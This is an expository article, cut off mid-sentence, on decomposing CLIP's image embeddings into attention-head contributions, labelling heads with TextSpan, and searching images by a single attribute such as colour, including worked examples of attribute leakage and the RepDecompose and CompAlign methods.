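# Finding the parts of a multimodal model that encode one attribute, and searching images by that attribute alone

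## How CLIP turns an image into a vector, and why similarity search mixes attributes

Image search by example takes one picture and returns the pictures in a collection that most resemble it. Suppose a user has a photograph of a black dog on a lawn. She may want other dogs of any colour, or other black things, such as a car or a cat. An ordinary similarity search doesn't let her specify which. It uses a model to turn every picture into a vector (a long list of numbers), then ranks the collection by how close each picture's vector is to that of her photograph. Animal category and colour are attributes, meaning kinds of property that an image can have, and "dog" and "black" are attribute values. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to find the parts of this model whose output varies with one attribute, and then compare images by those parts alone.

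Image similarity is ambiguous for people too. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) showed people three images at a time, named an aspect such as lighting or pose, and asked which image was the odd one out. They collected about a million votes on some 24,000 triplets, because the right answer for one aspect is often wrong for another. One of their examples shows a statue of a cow with four candidate matches. It is hard to say which candidate is most similar overall, but the choice becomes clear once someone names the cow's colour, its pose or the background.

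*Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in CLIP, the image model at the centre of this research. Its example is a search with a pastel watercolour of a corgi seen from a low angle. A photograph of a corgi against a plain wall might rank above or below a similar watercolour of a Labrador, and the user can neither predict nor control the order. CLIP also mixes attributes unevenly. *CLAY* (2026), a paper on image search under a stated condition, gives plain CLIP a retrieval score of 71.1 for shape and 17.1 for colour.

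### CLIP and the joint space

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings, and the space they share is called the joint space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. To cover many visual concepts, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query.

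Closeness in the joint space means cosine similarity. For an image $I$ and a text $t$, with encoders $M_{\text{image}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$,

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}.$$

The numerator is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the value depend only on the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The same formula compares two images, with the second image's embedding in place of the text's.

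Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs, where $N$ was 32,768. Each batch allows $N\times N$ ways of matching an image to a text, of which only $N$ are real. The training procedure adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the other $N^2-N$. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$ for a learned temperature that sets how sharply differences in similarity count, the quantity to minimise is

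$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term measures how well the model picks the text that belongs to a given image, and the second measures how well it picks the image that belongs to a given text. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but found this much less efficient.

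A trained CLIP model can classify images into categories without a labelled training set for them, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each category name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the resulting sentences, and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

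CLIP's training objective does not require the image encoder to represent separate attributes in separate places. One caption for the black dog may mention the breed, another the colour, another the park. The encoder computes the image's vector without access to the caption, so a vector reasonably near all of them serves the objective well. That is an inference from the objective, but Radford and colleagues found a consequence of it. Zero-shot CLIP, which uses only the names of the categories, did as well on average as a classifier trained on four example images per category using the same CLIP features. Their explanation is that words specify a concept directly, while a single image contains many concepts and does not indicate which one is meant. A search that starts from a photograph has the same problem. Our user could type "black" instead, but that works only for values she can put into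 words, and for an unusual fabric pattern the picture may be the best query she has.

### The vision transformer as a running sum

Radford and colleagues built two kinds of image encoder, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Research on separating attributes mostly uses vision transformers, because their output splits exactly into contributions from identifiable parts. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The model cuts an image into square patches. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The model maps the pixels of each patch to a vector, called a token, and adds to it a vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts an extra token at the front, called the class token, which starts out the same for every image. By the last layer, the class token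 contains information from the patches, and its final state represents the whole image.

Every layer has two blocks. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens through several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. Its output for a token is a weighted average of the tokens' values, with more weight on tokens whose keys better match that token's query. These attention weights sum to one. The second block is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately through two linear maps with a non-linear function between them. Its hidden units are called neurons. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and their ViT-Large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 in total.

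What matters most here is how the blocks connect. A block does not overwrite the tokens but adds its output to them, an arrangement called a residual connection. If $Z^{l}$ holds all the tokens after layer $l$, and MSA stands for the multi-head attention block, then

$$\hat Z^{l}=\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})+Z^{l-1},\qquad Z^{l}=\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})+\hat Z^{l}.$$

The class token is therefore a running sum: its starting value, plus everything that every block has added to it. CLIP multiplies the final sum by a matrix $P$ to move it into the joint space, and since multiplication by a matrix distributes over addition, one can multiply each summand separately. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to write the embedding as

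$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c^{\,l,h}(I)+\sum_{l}m^{\,l}(I),$$

where "cls" picks out the class token, $c^{\,l,h}(I)$ comes from head $h$ of layer $l$, and $m^{\,l}(I)$ comes from the MLP of layer $l$. A head's term is itself a weighted sum over the tokens:

$$c^{\,l,h}(I)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i^{\,l,h}\,P\,W_{VO}^{\,l,h}\,z_i^{\,l-1}.$$

Here $z_i^{\,l-1}$ is token $i$ as it enters the layer, $\alpha_i^{\,l,h}$ is the head's attention weight from the class token to token $i$, and $W_{VO}^{\,l,h}$ is a matrix fixed by training. Heads and MLPs are components, meaning parts of the network whose output we can separate from the rest. Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution. The terms are vectors in the joint space, so we can compare a single head's output with the embedding of a text. Gandelsman and colleagues used this comparison to label heads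 with words.

The formulas above omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step before the final projection $P$. To account for it, Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation that the step uses for each image, absorb the scaling into $P$, and divide the leftover constant equally among the attention terms. A component's "direct" contribution excludes any effect it has on the embedding by changing the input of later components.

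The sum also makes plain why similarity search mixes attributes. Number the terms of the embedding $c_1, c_2, \dots$ in any order. The inner product of the embeddings of two images is then

$$\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),M_{\text{image}}(I')\rangle=\sum_{k}\sum_{m}\langle c_k(I),c_m(I')\rangle.$$

If some heads respond mainly to colour and others mainly to animal category, this one total combines agreement on colour with agreement on category, each with the weight it acquired in training. A white dog can outrank a black car because the category terms are larger. To prevent this, the user would have to change which terms enter the total, which an ordinary search doesn't allow.

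### Testing what a component contributes

To learn whether a component matters, researchers remove its contribution and measure what gets worse. They usually use mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset. The component then adds the same vector for every image, so it can no longer help tell images apart, but the sum of all the components' outputs stays roughly where it usually is in the space. If the component already added nearly the same vector to every image, mean ablation changes almost nothing.

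Gandelsman and colleagues applied mean ablation to the direct contributions of all the MLPs at once in three CLIP models trained on a public dataset of image-text pairs. ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L, by 3.2 points in the smaller ViT-B, and by 1.7 points in the larger ViT-H. They could also ablate the attention blocks in all but the last four layers with little loss of accuracy, but ablating those four as well reduced it drastically. For ViT-L, this narrows the search from 384 heads to 64. Other vision transformers do not always depend so heavily on their last layers. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the decomposition to other architectures and ablated layers progressively from the last one backwards. Accuracy quickly fell to zero in CLIP, but in models trained on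 ImageNet it declined gradually and reached zero only after they had ablated more than half the layers. They attribute the slower decline to redundant storage of useful features.

The ablation changes only what a component adds directly to the class token. The late heads still receive everything the earlier blocks computed, so these results do not show that MLPs and early layers are dispensable. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured part of what these direct contributions leave out. They define a neuron's second-order effect as the part of its output that passes through later attention heads and from there straight to the embedding. They compare it with the indirect effect, which is measured by replacing the neuron's activation with its mean and running the rest of the network on the altered values.

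A component's indirect effect covers every path to the output, but it can understate what the component does. Neural networks often self-repair, meaning that later parts compensate when one part fails. In a small CLIP model, mean-ablating the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, while mean-ablating their indirect effects reduced it only to 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair. Direct contributions avoid this problem because nothing downstream recomputes when one edits the final sum. However, they identify only where an attribute enters the embedding, not where in the network the model computed it.

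A drop in accuracy after ablation is not enough to link a component to an attribute, because removing any set of heads may change the result. As a control, the experimenter performs the same intervention on randomly chosen heads and attributes only the difference in results to the selected heads. In an experiment on classifying birds, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated 10 random heads, repeated this five times, and used the best of the five results as the baseline, which is stricter than using the average.

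For retrieval the common score is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the correct images stand near the top of the ranking. Which images count as correct depends on the attribute under test: for colour, every black object is a correct match for the black dog. For one query $q$ with $R$ correct images in a collection of $n$, the average precision is

$$\mathrm{AP}(q)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{Prec}(k)\,\mathrm{rel}(k),$$

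where $\mathrm{rel}(k)$ is 1 if the image at rank $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{Prec}(k)$ is the share of correct images among the first $k$. If there are three correct images and they stand at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the precisions at those ranks are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the average precision is 0.72. The mean over all queries, multiplied by 100, is the mAP.

The mAP scores are hard to compare between datasets because the score for a random ranking varies. It is about 10 for an attribute with ten equally common values and about 50 for an attribute with two. Fioresi and colleagues report mAPs between 25.2 and 43.7 for unmodified CLIP embeddings on three datasets, averaged over each dataset's attributes. These figures mean little without knowing how many values each attribute has.

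### The two tasks

Searching by one attribute with the model's own components involves two tasks. The first is to find the components that track the attribute. A useful component is specialised, meaning that its output varies with the chosen attribute and not with others. A head whose output changes as much between dogs and cars as between black and white dogs responds to colour but is not much use for a colour search. The selection may be a single head or a group. Balasubramanian and colleagues argue for groups because one component may encode several attributes and one attribute may need several components.

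The second task is to compare images with the selected components only. If $S$ is the selected set, one adds up just those contributions and takes the cosine similarity of the partial sums:

$$z_S(I)=\sum_{k\in S}c_k(I),\qquad \mathrm{sim}_S(I,I')=\frac{\langle z_S(I),z_S(I')\rangle}{\lVert z_S(I)\rVert\,\lVert z_S(I')\rVert}.$$

Balasubramanian and colleagues search in this way. Gandelsman and colleagues use one head at a time and the plain inner product, which also favours images where the head's output vector is long. Neither version requires retraining, but the system must store or recompute the separate contributions, because the final embedding alone isn't enough to recover them.

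With well-chosen colour components, the black car should rank close to the black dog, and the white dog should rank well below both. If dogs of every colour still rank at the top, the selected components also encode animal category. This unwanted category information is called leakage, and it can persist even when every selected component tracks colour.

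## Labelling CLIP's attention heads with text and searching with one head

Gandelsman and colleagues were the first to search images with single CLIP heads, in work released in 2023 and presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used ViT-L and looked only at layers 20 to 23 (counting from zero), because most of the direct contribution comes from these last four attention layers. The four layers have 64 heads in total, few enough for a person to examine one at a time. L22.H6 means head 6 of layer 22.

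A head draws its output from the image patches and the class token. To test how much the class token contributes, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated its part of every head's output. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point, to 74.38%, and to 73.87% when they also mean-ablated the MLPs. So nearly all of what these heads contribute to classification comes from the patches.

### Describing a head with TextSpan

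A head's contribution in ViT-L is a vector with 768 entries, and its inner product with a text's embedding measures how well the two match. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for texts that account for how a head's output varies from image to image. Picking the texts that match best on average would also have given descriptions to heads that add almost the same vector to every image, and such heads do nothing to tell images apart.

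Let $c_1,\dots,c_K$ be one head's outputs for $K$ images and $c_{\text{avg}}$ their average. For a set of texts $\mathcal T$, let $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the subspace of those texts' embeddings. The variance that the texts explain is

$$V(\mathcal T)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c_k-c_{\text{avg}})\big\rVert^2 .$$

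The aim is to find the $m$ texts that make this quantity as large as possible. Each direction has to be the embedding of some text, and no formula gives the best set under that constraint. Without it, principal component analysis would give the exact answer. The TextSpan algorithm therefore adds one text at a time, always choosing the one that looks best at that step, much as matching pursuit does in signal processing. It works as follows.

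1. Stack the head's outputs for the $K$ images as the rows of a matrix $C$. Stack the embeddings of the $M$ candidate texts as the rows of a matrix $R$, keeping only the part of each embedding that lies in the space spanned by the head's outputs.
2. Compute all the inner products between texts and outputs, $D=RC^{\top}$. Row $j$ of $D$ shows how strongly text $j$ matches the head's output on each image.
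3. Choose the text $j^*$ whose row has the largest variance.
4. Remove the chosen direction $r=R[j^*]$ from every row $x$ of both matrices: $x\leftarrow x-\dfrac{\langle x,r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$.
5. Return to step 2 until there are $m$ texts.

An invented example in two dimensions shows why step 4 matters. Suppose a head's outputs vary independently along two axes, with variance 4 along the first and 1 along the second. The pool holds three texts: "dog" at (1, 0), "puppy" at (0.9, 0.44) and "red" at (0, 1). Their scores are 4, about 3.4 and 1, so TextSpan picks "dog" first. Removing the first axis leaves only (0, 0.44) of "puppy", which now scores about 0.2, while "red" still scores 1. TextSpan therefore picks "red" second, and the two texts cover both axes along which the head's output varies. A plain ranking by score would have picked "puppy" second.

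The remainder of "puppy" points in the same direction as "red" and would explain as much variance. TextSpan picks "red" because the score also grows with the length of the text's remaining vector. That seems sensible, since a text that has lost most of its embedding is a poor name for a direction. Later entries in a head's list still need some caution, because their directions may not match the texts as a person would read them. The fifth direction, for example, is what is left of the fifth text's embedding after TextSpan removes the first four directions.

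TextSpan can describe a head only with sentences from the pool it is given. To build the pool, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short characteristics that could apply to many kinds of image, one per sentence, and gave samples such as "Wildlife in their natural habitat" and "An image with cold green tones". They then asked for more sentences that fit patterns they had noticed in the first results, such as colours and letters, which brought the pool to 3,498. An attribute with many sentences in the pool has more chances to fill a head's list, so these additions may have made the colour and letter heads look more uniform. The pool also contains some errors, such as the first text for L20.H3, "Intrica wood carvingte", which is presumably a garbled "intricate wood carving".

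To test whether the chosen texts cover what the heads contribute, the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that lies in the subspace of its texts. They also mean-ablated the MLPs and the earlier attention layers. With 60 texts per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, about 2.5 points below the full model, and mean-ablating the MLPs alone accounts for 1.1 of those points. They tried lists of 10 to 60 texts and compared the ChatGPT sentences with two other pools of 3,498 entries, the most common English words and random vectors. The ChatGPT sentences gave the highest accuracy at every list size.

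The result for 60 texts is less impressive than it looks because each head's output can vary in only about 64 of the 768 dimensions. ViT-L divides the 1,024 entries of each token among 16 heads, so each head's output passes through a vector of 64 numbers before it returns to full length. Sixty different directions within that space will cover most of it whether or not they correspond to meaningful texts. The comparison with random vectors is better evidence that the sentences matter, particularly for short lists, where the choice of directions makes more difference.

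### From lists of texts to labels

TextSpan produces a list of sentences for each head, and a person has to decide that "Curious wildlife" and "Majestic soaring birds" amount to "animals". For ViT-L, the researchers read each head's texts and labelled its role by hand. They give no rule for how many texts must agree before a head gets a label. The table shows the nine heads they selected as examples, with the first two or three texts for each.

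| Head | Label | First texts in the list |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H6 | Animals | Curious wildlife; Majestic soaring birds; An image with dogs |
| L22.H3 | Objects | An image of legs; A jacket; A helmet |
| L22.H11 | Colours | A charcoal gray color; Sepia-toned photograph; Minimalist white backdrop |
| L23.H10 | Counting | Image with six subjects; Image with four people; An image of the number 3 |
| L22.H1 | Shapes | A semicircular arch; An isosceles triangle; An oval |
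| L22.H2 | Locations | Urban park greenery; Cozy home interior; Urban subway station |
| L21.H11 | Geo-locations | Photo captured in the Arizona desert; Picture taken in Alberta, Canada |
| L22.H8 | Letters | A photo with the letter V; A photo with the letter F |
| L23.H12 | Textures | Artwork with pointillism technique; Artwork with woven basket design |

Some of these labels fit their texts better than others. The remaining two texts for the "objects" head are a scarf and a table, so four of its five concern people's bodies or what they wear. The "counting" head has texts about numbers of people but also about written numbers, including "The number fifteen". Searching with this head for pictures of two dogs might also return a picture of the digit 2. Two of the five texts for the "colours" head, "Minimalist white backdrop" and "High-contrast black and white", describe a whole photograph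 better than a thing in it. The user with a photograph of a black dog on a lawn wants other black things, but this head may return other photographs with a lot of black and green in them.

The texture entry doesn't match the paper's complete listing, which assigns the same five texts to L22.H0 and gives L23.H12 a list that begins with polka dots, stripes and checks. Both heads seem to respond to surface patterns, so the texture label still fits, but anyone reusing the texture head should check which of the two they have.

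The complete listing also shows that one attribute often appears in several heads. In layers 21 and 22 alone, five heads have lists made up mostly of colours. For example, L21.H9 has blue, purple, pink and orange, and L22.H10 has yellow, orange, green and pink. "An image with dogs" is among the first five texts of four heads in those two layers, including one whose other texts are about women, men and children. A search with a single colour head therefore leaves out what the other colour heads add, and the user has to decide which to use.

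Gandelsman and colleagues checked the texts in two ways. They retrieved the images on which a head's output best matched each of its top texts, and for three randomly chosen heads the images fitted the text in most cases. Because a head's output is a sum over image patches, they could also see which patches push the output towards a given text. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the text that best matched the output of L22.H13 was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower were responsible. Both checks support the claim that the head's output changes with what the text describes. Neither shows whether the output stays the same when something else in the picture changes, which a search by one attribute also requires.

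Labelling heads by hand is slow, and another reader might choose different labels. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, a follow-up co-written by Gandelsman, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) labelled five heads themselves and gave these to ChatGPT as examples for labelling the rest. They did this for the last four layers of six CLIP models, three from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP. They then defined two scores for the results.

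Their association score is the share of heads for which a person judged that at least three texts fit the assigned label. The highest score among the six models is 0.562, for ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, the same kind of model that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled by hand. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 scores 0.453, and the four smaller models range from 0.145 to 0.437.

The other score, which Madasu and colleagues call entanglement, measures how often different heads have the same label. It is 0.343 for the LAION-2B ViT-L-14 and 0.359 for OpenAI's, against 0.437 to 0.541 for the smaller models. They conclude from both scores that larger CLIP models are easier to interpret, though only two of the six models are large. Neither score measures leakage. A model in which every head had a different label would score zero for entanglement even if its "colours" head also varied strongly with the kind of object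 in the picture. The entanglement score also depends on the wording of the labels. If ChatGPT labels two heads "colours" and "colour palette" instead of calling both "colours", the score is lower although the model is the same.

Other work gives some support for the letter heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), a paper on how CLIP reads text inside images, notes that a 2025 study using the geometry of head outputs also reported letter-reading heads in late layers. Because that study used a different method, the letter-reading role is less likely to be a product of the sentence pool.

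### Searching with one head

With a labelled head in hand, the search itself is simple. For a query image $I$, Gandelsman and colleagues compute

$$s_{l,h}(I,I')=\big\langle c^{\,l,h}(I),\,c^{\,l,h}(I')\big\rangle$$

for every other image $I'$ in the dataset and return the images with the highest values. The text encoder plays no part at this point, because the texts served only to choose the head.

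In one of the paper's examples, a colour head returns images with black-and-white objects, while a counting head returns images with two objects for the same query. The paper shows the four nearest images for each head, and Gandelsman and colleagues' project page shows the eight nearest under the heading "Emergent similarity metrics in CLIP".

Madasu and colleagues built the search into a public tool, CLIP-InterpreT. For a photograph of pandas, a colour head of OpenAI's ViT-B-16 returns images with similar colour patterns, and an animal head returns animals. For a photograph of the Taj Mahal, a "style" head returns buildings in a similar style. The tool can also add together the outputs of all heads with the same label and compare the sums by cosine similarity. This is a simple form of searching with several components, which later work developed further. With the colour heads combined, a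 picture of a tiger returns four images that share its orange, black and green. The green presumably comes from the vegetation around the tiger, which would mean that these heads respond to the colours of the whole picture rather than just the animal's. The tiger example comes from the model with the lowest association score of the six, 0.145, so the search can return convincing neighbours even when few heads have consistent texts.

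All of this evidence consists of example images. Neither paper gives a retrieval score, such as mAP, or compares the labelled heads with randomly chosen ones, so it is hard to tell how often the search works. Any two photographs have many things in common. Someone who knows that a head is labelled "colours" will tend to notice shared colours among four neighbours, and might find some other similarity if the head had no label. When an animal head returns animals for a picture of pandas, the result shows little, because ordinary CLIP search would very likely do the same. A colour or counting head that returns different kinds of object is more informative, because its results differ from those the whole embedding tends to favour.

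Measuring this properly would require a collection in which every image is labelled with several attributes. One could then count how many top results share the query's colour and how many share its animal category. A good colour head would score high on the first count and no better than chance on the second. Gandelsman and colleagues used the head labels in one test with numerical results, where they removed the location heads from a bird classifier. That test measured classification rather than search.

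The formula has a technical weakness too. TextSpan's objective subtracts the head's average output, whereas the search formula keeps it. Write each output as the average plus a deviation, $c(I)=c_{\text{avg}}+d(I)$. For a fixed query $I$, the order of the results then depends only on

$$\langle c_{\text{avg}},\,d(I')\rangle+\langle d(I),\,d(I')\rangle .$$

The second term compares the two images. The first term does not depend on the query, so it favours the same images in every search. If the average output is large compared with the deviations, some images will keep appearing in the results whatever the query. Subtracting the average before taking inner products would remove this effect. The paper does not report how large the effect is for the labelled heads.

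### A worked example of leakage

Suppose a collection contains a white dog and a black car, and the query is the black dog. The numbers that follow are invented. Let every image vector have an animal part of size 3 and a colour part of size 1. The two dogs have the same animal part, while the car, which is not an animal, has one at right angles to theirs. Black and white are likewise at right angles. With one coordinate each for dog, car, black and white, the vectors are

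$$\text{black dog}=(3,0,1,0),\quad \text{white dog}=(3,0,0,1),\quad \text{black car}=(0,3,1,0).$$

The inner product of the black dog with the white dog is $3\times3=9$, and with the black car it is $1\times1=1$, so a search with the whole vector ranks the white dog far above the black car. If one head contains only the colour part, its output is (0, 0, 1, 0) for both black images and (0, 0, 0, 1) for the white dog. A search with that head gives the black car a score of 1 and the white dog a score of 0, which is the ranking the user wanted.

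A real head may encode more than one attribute. If the colour head also encodes object identity, with size 2, its outputs are (2, 0, 1, 0) for the black dog, (2, 0, 0, 1) for the white dog and (0, 2, 1, 0) for the black car. Against the black dog, the white dog scores 4 and the car scores 1, so the white dog ranks first again.

| What the search compares | White dog | Black car | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
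| Whole vector | 9 | 1 | White dog |
| Pure colour head | 0 | 1 | Black car |
| Colour head that also carries object identity | 4 | 1 | White dog |

This happens even though the head encodes colour just as strongly as before. The score depends on the square of each size, so if identity has size $s$ in the head and colour has size 1, the white dog scores $s^2$ and the black car scores 1. The black car ranks first only if $s$ is below 1. Cosine similarity gives the same order, because all three vectors have the same length. In the last case, it changes the scores from 4 and 1 to 0.8 and 0.2.

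One might hope that TextSpan would expose such a head by listing objects among its texts. In a short list it may not, because it ranks single directions by their variance, and object identity can be spread over many directions. Suppose the collection has 10 colours and 50 kinds of object, all equally common and independent of each other, each with its own direction in the head and a matching text in the pool. Colours have size 1 and objects size 2, as before. An output that has size $a$ along a direction for a fraction $p$ of the images, and zero for the others, has variance $a^2p(1-p)$ there. For one colour that gives

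$$1^2\times\tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{9}{10}=0.09,$$

and for one kind of object it gives

$$2^2\times\tfrac{1}{50}\times\tfrac{49}{50}\approx 0.078.$$

TextSpan would therefore list all ten colours before the first object, and a person who read the first five texts would label the head "colours". But more than 80% of the head's variation comes from the kind of object, because the 50 object directions together have a variance of 3.92, against 0.9 for the ten colours. In a search, the white dog would still outscore the black car by 4 to 1.

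A trained model is unlikely to be arranged this neatly. For example, if all animals shared one strong direction, a text about animals might well appear near the top of the list. Reading further down the list would also reveal the objects, which start at the eleventh text. TextSpan ran with up to 60 texts per head, but the published lists stop at five. Until someone measures how a head's output responds to other attributes, a list containing only colours is weak evidence that the head is suitable for a colour search.

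### Heads without a clear role

Many of the 64 heads do not even have a clean list. The first five texts of L22.H9 concern food, soap bubbles, a music performance, hands in an embrace and futuristic technology. Those of L20.H5 include Samoa, the letter K and the Colorado Rockies. Gandelsman and colleagues state that not every head follows a single attribute and offer three possible explanations. Some heads may have no coherent role, the sentence pool may lack descriptions of the attribute a head follows, or several heads may produce outputs that make sense only in combination.

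These possibilities have different consequences for search. If the pool is the problem, a larger or better one would make some of the unclear heads usable without changing the method. If heads work in combination, labelling them one at a time will miss attributes that the model represents, and one has to look for groups of heads. Balasubramanian and colleagues later moved toward this by scoring all components for a chosen attribute. If a head mixes unrelated things, neither a better pool nor grouping will make it useful alone, and one would have to divide its output further.

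Dividing components further has not always produced clean units. Gandelsman and colleagues had suggested extending their analysis to CLIP models based on ResNet, a type of convolutional network. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) does this for the network's last layer, using pairs of one neuron and one attention head, which are smaller units than whole heads. Some pairs look fairly specific in example searches, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This evidence comes from looking at examples in a different architecture, so it does not settle what the unclear heads in ViT-L are doing, but it suggests that a better sentence pool would not clarify all of them.

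The other limit Gandelsman and colleagues name is that they studied only direct contributions. The heads in layer 20 also change the input to the three layers after them, and TextSpan does not capture this effect. None of the nine example heads comes from layer 20. Some heads in that layer have coherent lists, such as one whose texts are mostly about numbers of people, but many of the others mix places, moods and objects. Some of these heads may mainly prepare information for later heads and add only a by-product to the final embedding, in which case their texts describe the by-product. A search by direct contributions could still use such a head if the by-product happened to follow one attribute. Finding out what the head does for the rest of the model would require analysing its indirect effects, which the researchers left to future work.

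## Scoring every component for a chosen attribute and searching with a group

Several of CLIP's heads have lists made up mostly of colours, and many others have lists with no common theme, so one label per head isn't enough for attribute search. In work presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, Balasubramanian and colleagues instead scored every component for each attribute, measuring how closely the component follows it. A search by colour can then use the three or nine components that score highest for colour, even if some of them also rank well for shape.

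They applied the method to CLIP and to five other vision transformers, which differ in architecture and training.

| Model | Training | Components scored |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | ImageNet photographs with category labels | 65 |
| DINO | ImageNet photographs without labels | 65 |
| DINOv2 | LVD-142M, a larger image collection, without labels | 65 |
| Swin | ImageNet photographs with category labels | 134 |
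| MaxViT | ImageNet photographs with category labels | 156 |

The components are attention heads and MLPs from the last layers, where ablation had the most effect. DeiT, for example, has 65 components: 12 heads in each of five attention blocks, plus five MLPs. Everything from earlier layers goes into one additional vector, so the parts still add up to the full embedding.

Some of these five models have outputs that are harder to split into contributions than CLIP's. Unlike CLIP, none of the five has a text encoder, so we cannot directly compare a component's output with a word.

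### Splitting the output of any vision transformer

Gandelsman and colleagues derived CLIP's sum by hand, using the fact that each block in a standard vision transformer adds to the class token. Swin computes attention within small windows of the image and merges neighbouring patches between stages, so an early head's output is transformed further before reaching the embedding. MaxViT alternates between attention within blocks and attention across a grid, and it also contains convolutions. Some models average all the tokens at the end instead of using a class token. Each of these designs would need its own derivation.

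Balasubramanian and colleagues automated the derivation with an algorithm called RepDecompose. While a model processes an image, the software can keep a computation graph, which is a record of every operation and its inputs. RepDecompose starts at the embedding and walks back through this graph, treating each operation according to its type:

- At a non-linear operation it stops and returns the result as a single contribution.
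- At a linear operation with one input, such as multiplication by a matrix, it splits the input first and then applies the operation to each part.
- At an operation that combines many vectors into one, such as an average over tokens, it keeps a separate part for each vector.
- At an operation with two inputs, such as the addition in a residual connection, it splits both inputs and keeps all the parts.

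As in the decomposition of CLIP, linear operations distribute over addition, so the parts add up to the original vector at every step of the walk.

A few less obvious operations can also be written as sums. A transformer places the outputs of its heads side by side in one long vector, which equals the sum of those outputs padded with zeros: $(a,b)=(a,0)+(0,b)$. If the model adds a constant, RepDecompose divides it equally among the parts. It handles layer normalisation as Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP.

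Without a further restriction, the walk would continue through a head into the earlier components that feed it and return terms such as "the effect of head A by way of head B". The number of terms would grow very quickly. Balasubramanian and colleagues cut the graph at the input of each component, which leaves only direct contributions. They also left convolutional blocks whole, so the decomposition of MaxViT is coarser than it could be.

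### Mapping the contributions into CLIP's space

The output of a DeiT head is a vector in DeiT's own space, where the embedding of the word "zebra" has no meaning. To connect the two, Balasubramanian and colleagues trained a set of linear maps with a method called CompAlign. Each component $i$ has its own map $f_i$, and the mapped contributions should add up to the embedding that CLIP produces for the same image:

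$$\sum_i f_i(c_i)\approx z_{\text{CLIP}}.$$

This requirement alone does not constrain the maps enough. Suppose two heads encode a photograph's location in the same way. The maps could double the first head's output and set the second's to zero without changing the sum, and the second head would then seem unrelated to location. A map could also change which attribute a single head mainly encodes. If a head's output varies by 3 along a shape direction and by 1 along a texture direction, multiplying the texture part by 5 makes the output vary more with texture than with shape.

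Balasubramanian and colleagues rule out such distortions with two conditions. If a vector $u$ is no longer than a vector $v$, then $f_i(u)$ must be no longer than $f_i(v)$. It must also be no longer than $f_j(v)$, where $f_j$ is a different map.

Only one kind of linear map meets both conditions. Take two vectors of equal length. Each is no longer than the other, so by the first condition their images under $f_i$ must also have equal length. The map therefore stretches every vector by the same factor. Applying the second condition to one vector under two different maps shows that all the maps must share this factor. A map that stretches all lengths equally also preserves angles, because inner products depend only on lengths:

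$$\langle u,v\rangle=\tfrac14\left(\lVert u+v\rVert^2-\lVert u-v\rVert^2\right).$$

Each $f_i$ must therefore be a rotation or reflection, up to a scaling factor shared by all components. In matrix terms, $f_i^{\top}f_i=kI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the constant $k$ is the same for every component. Maps with $k=1$ are called orthogonal.

CompAlign doesn't enforce this exactly but adds a penalty to the training loss:

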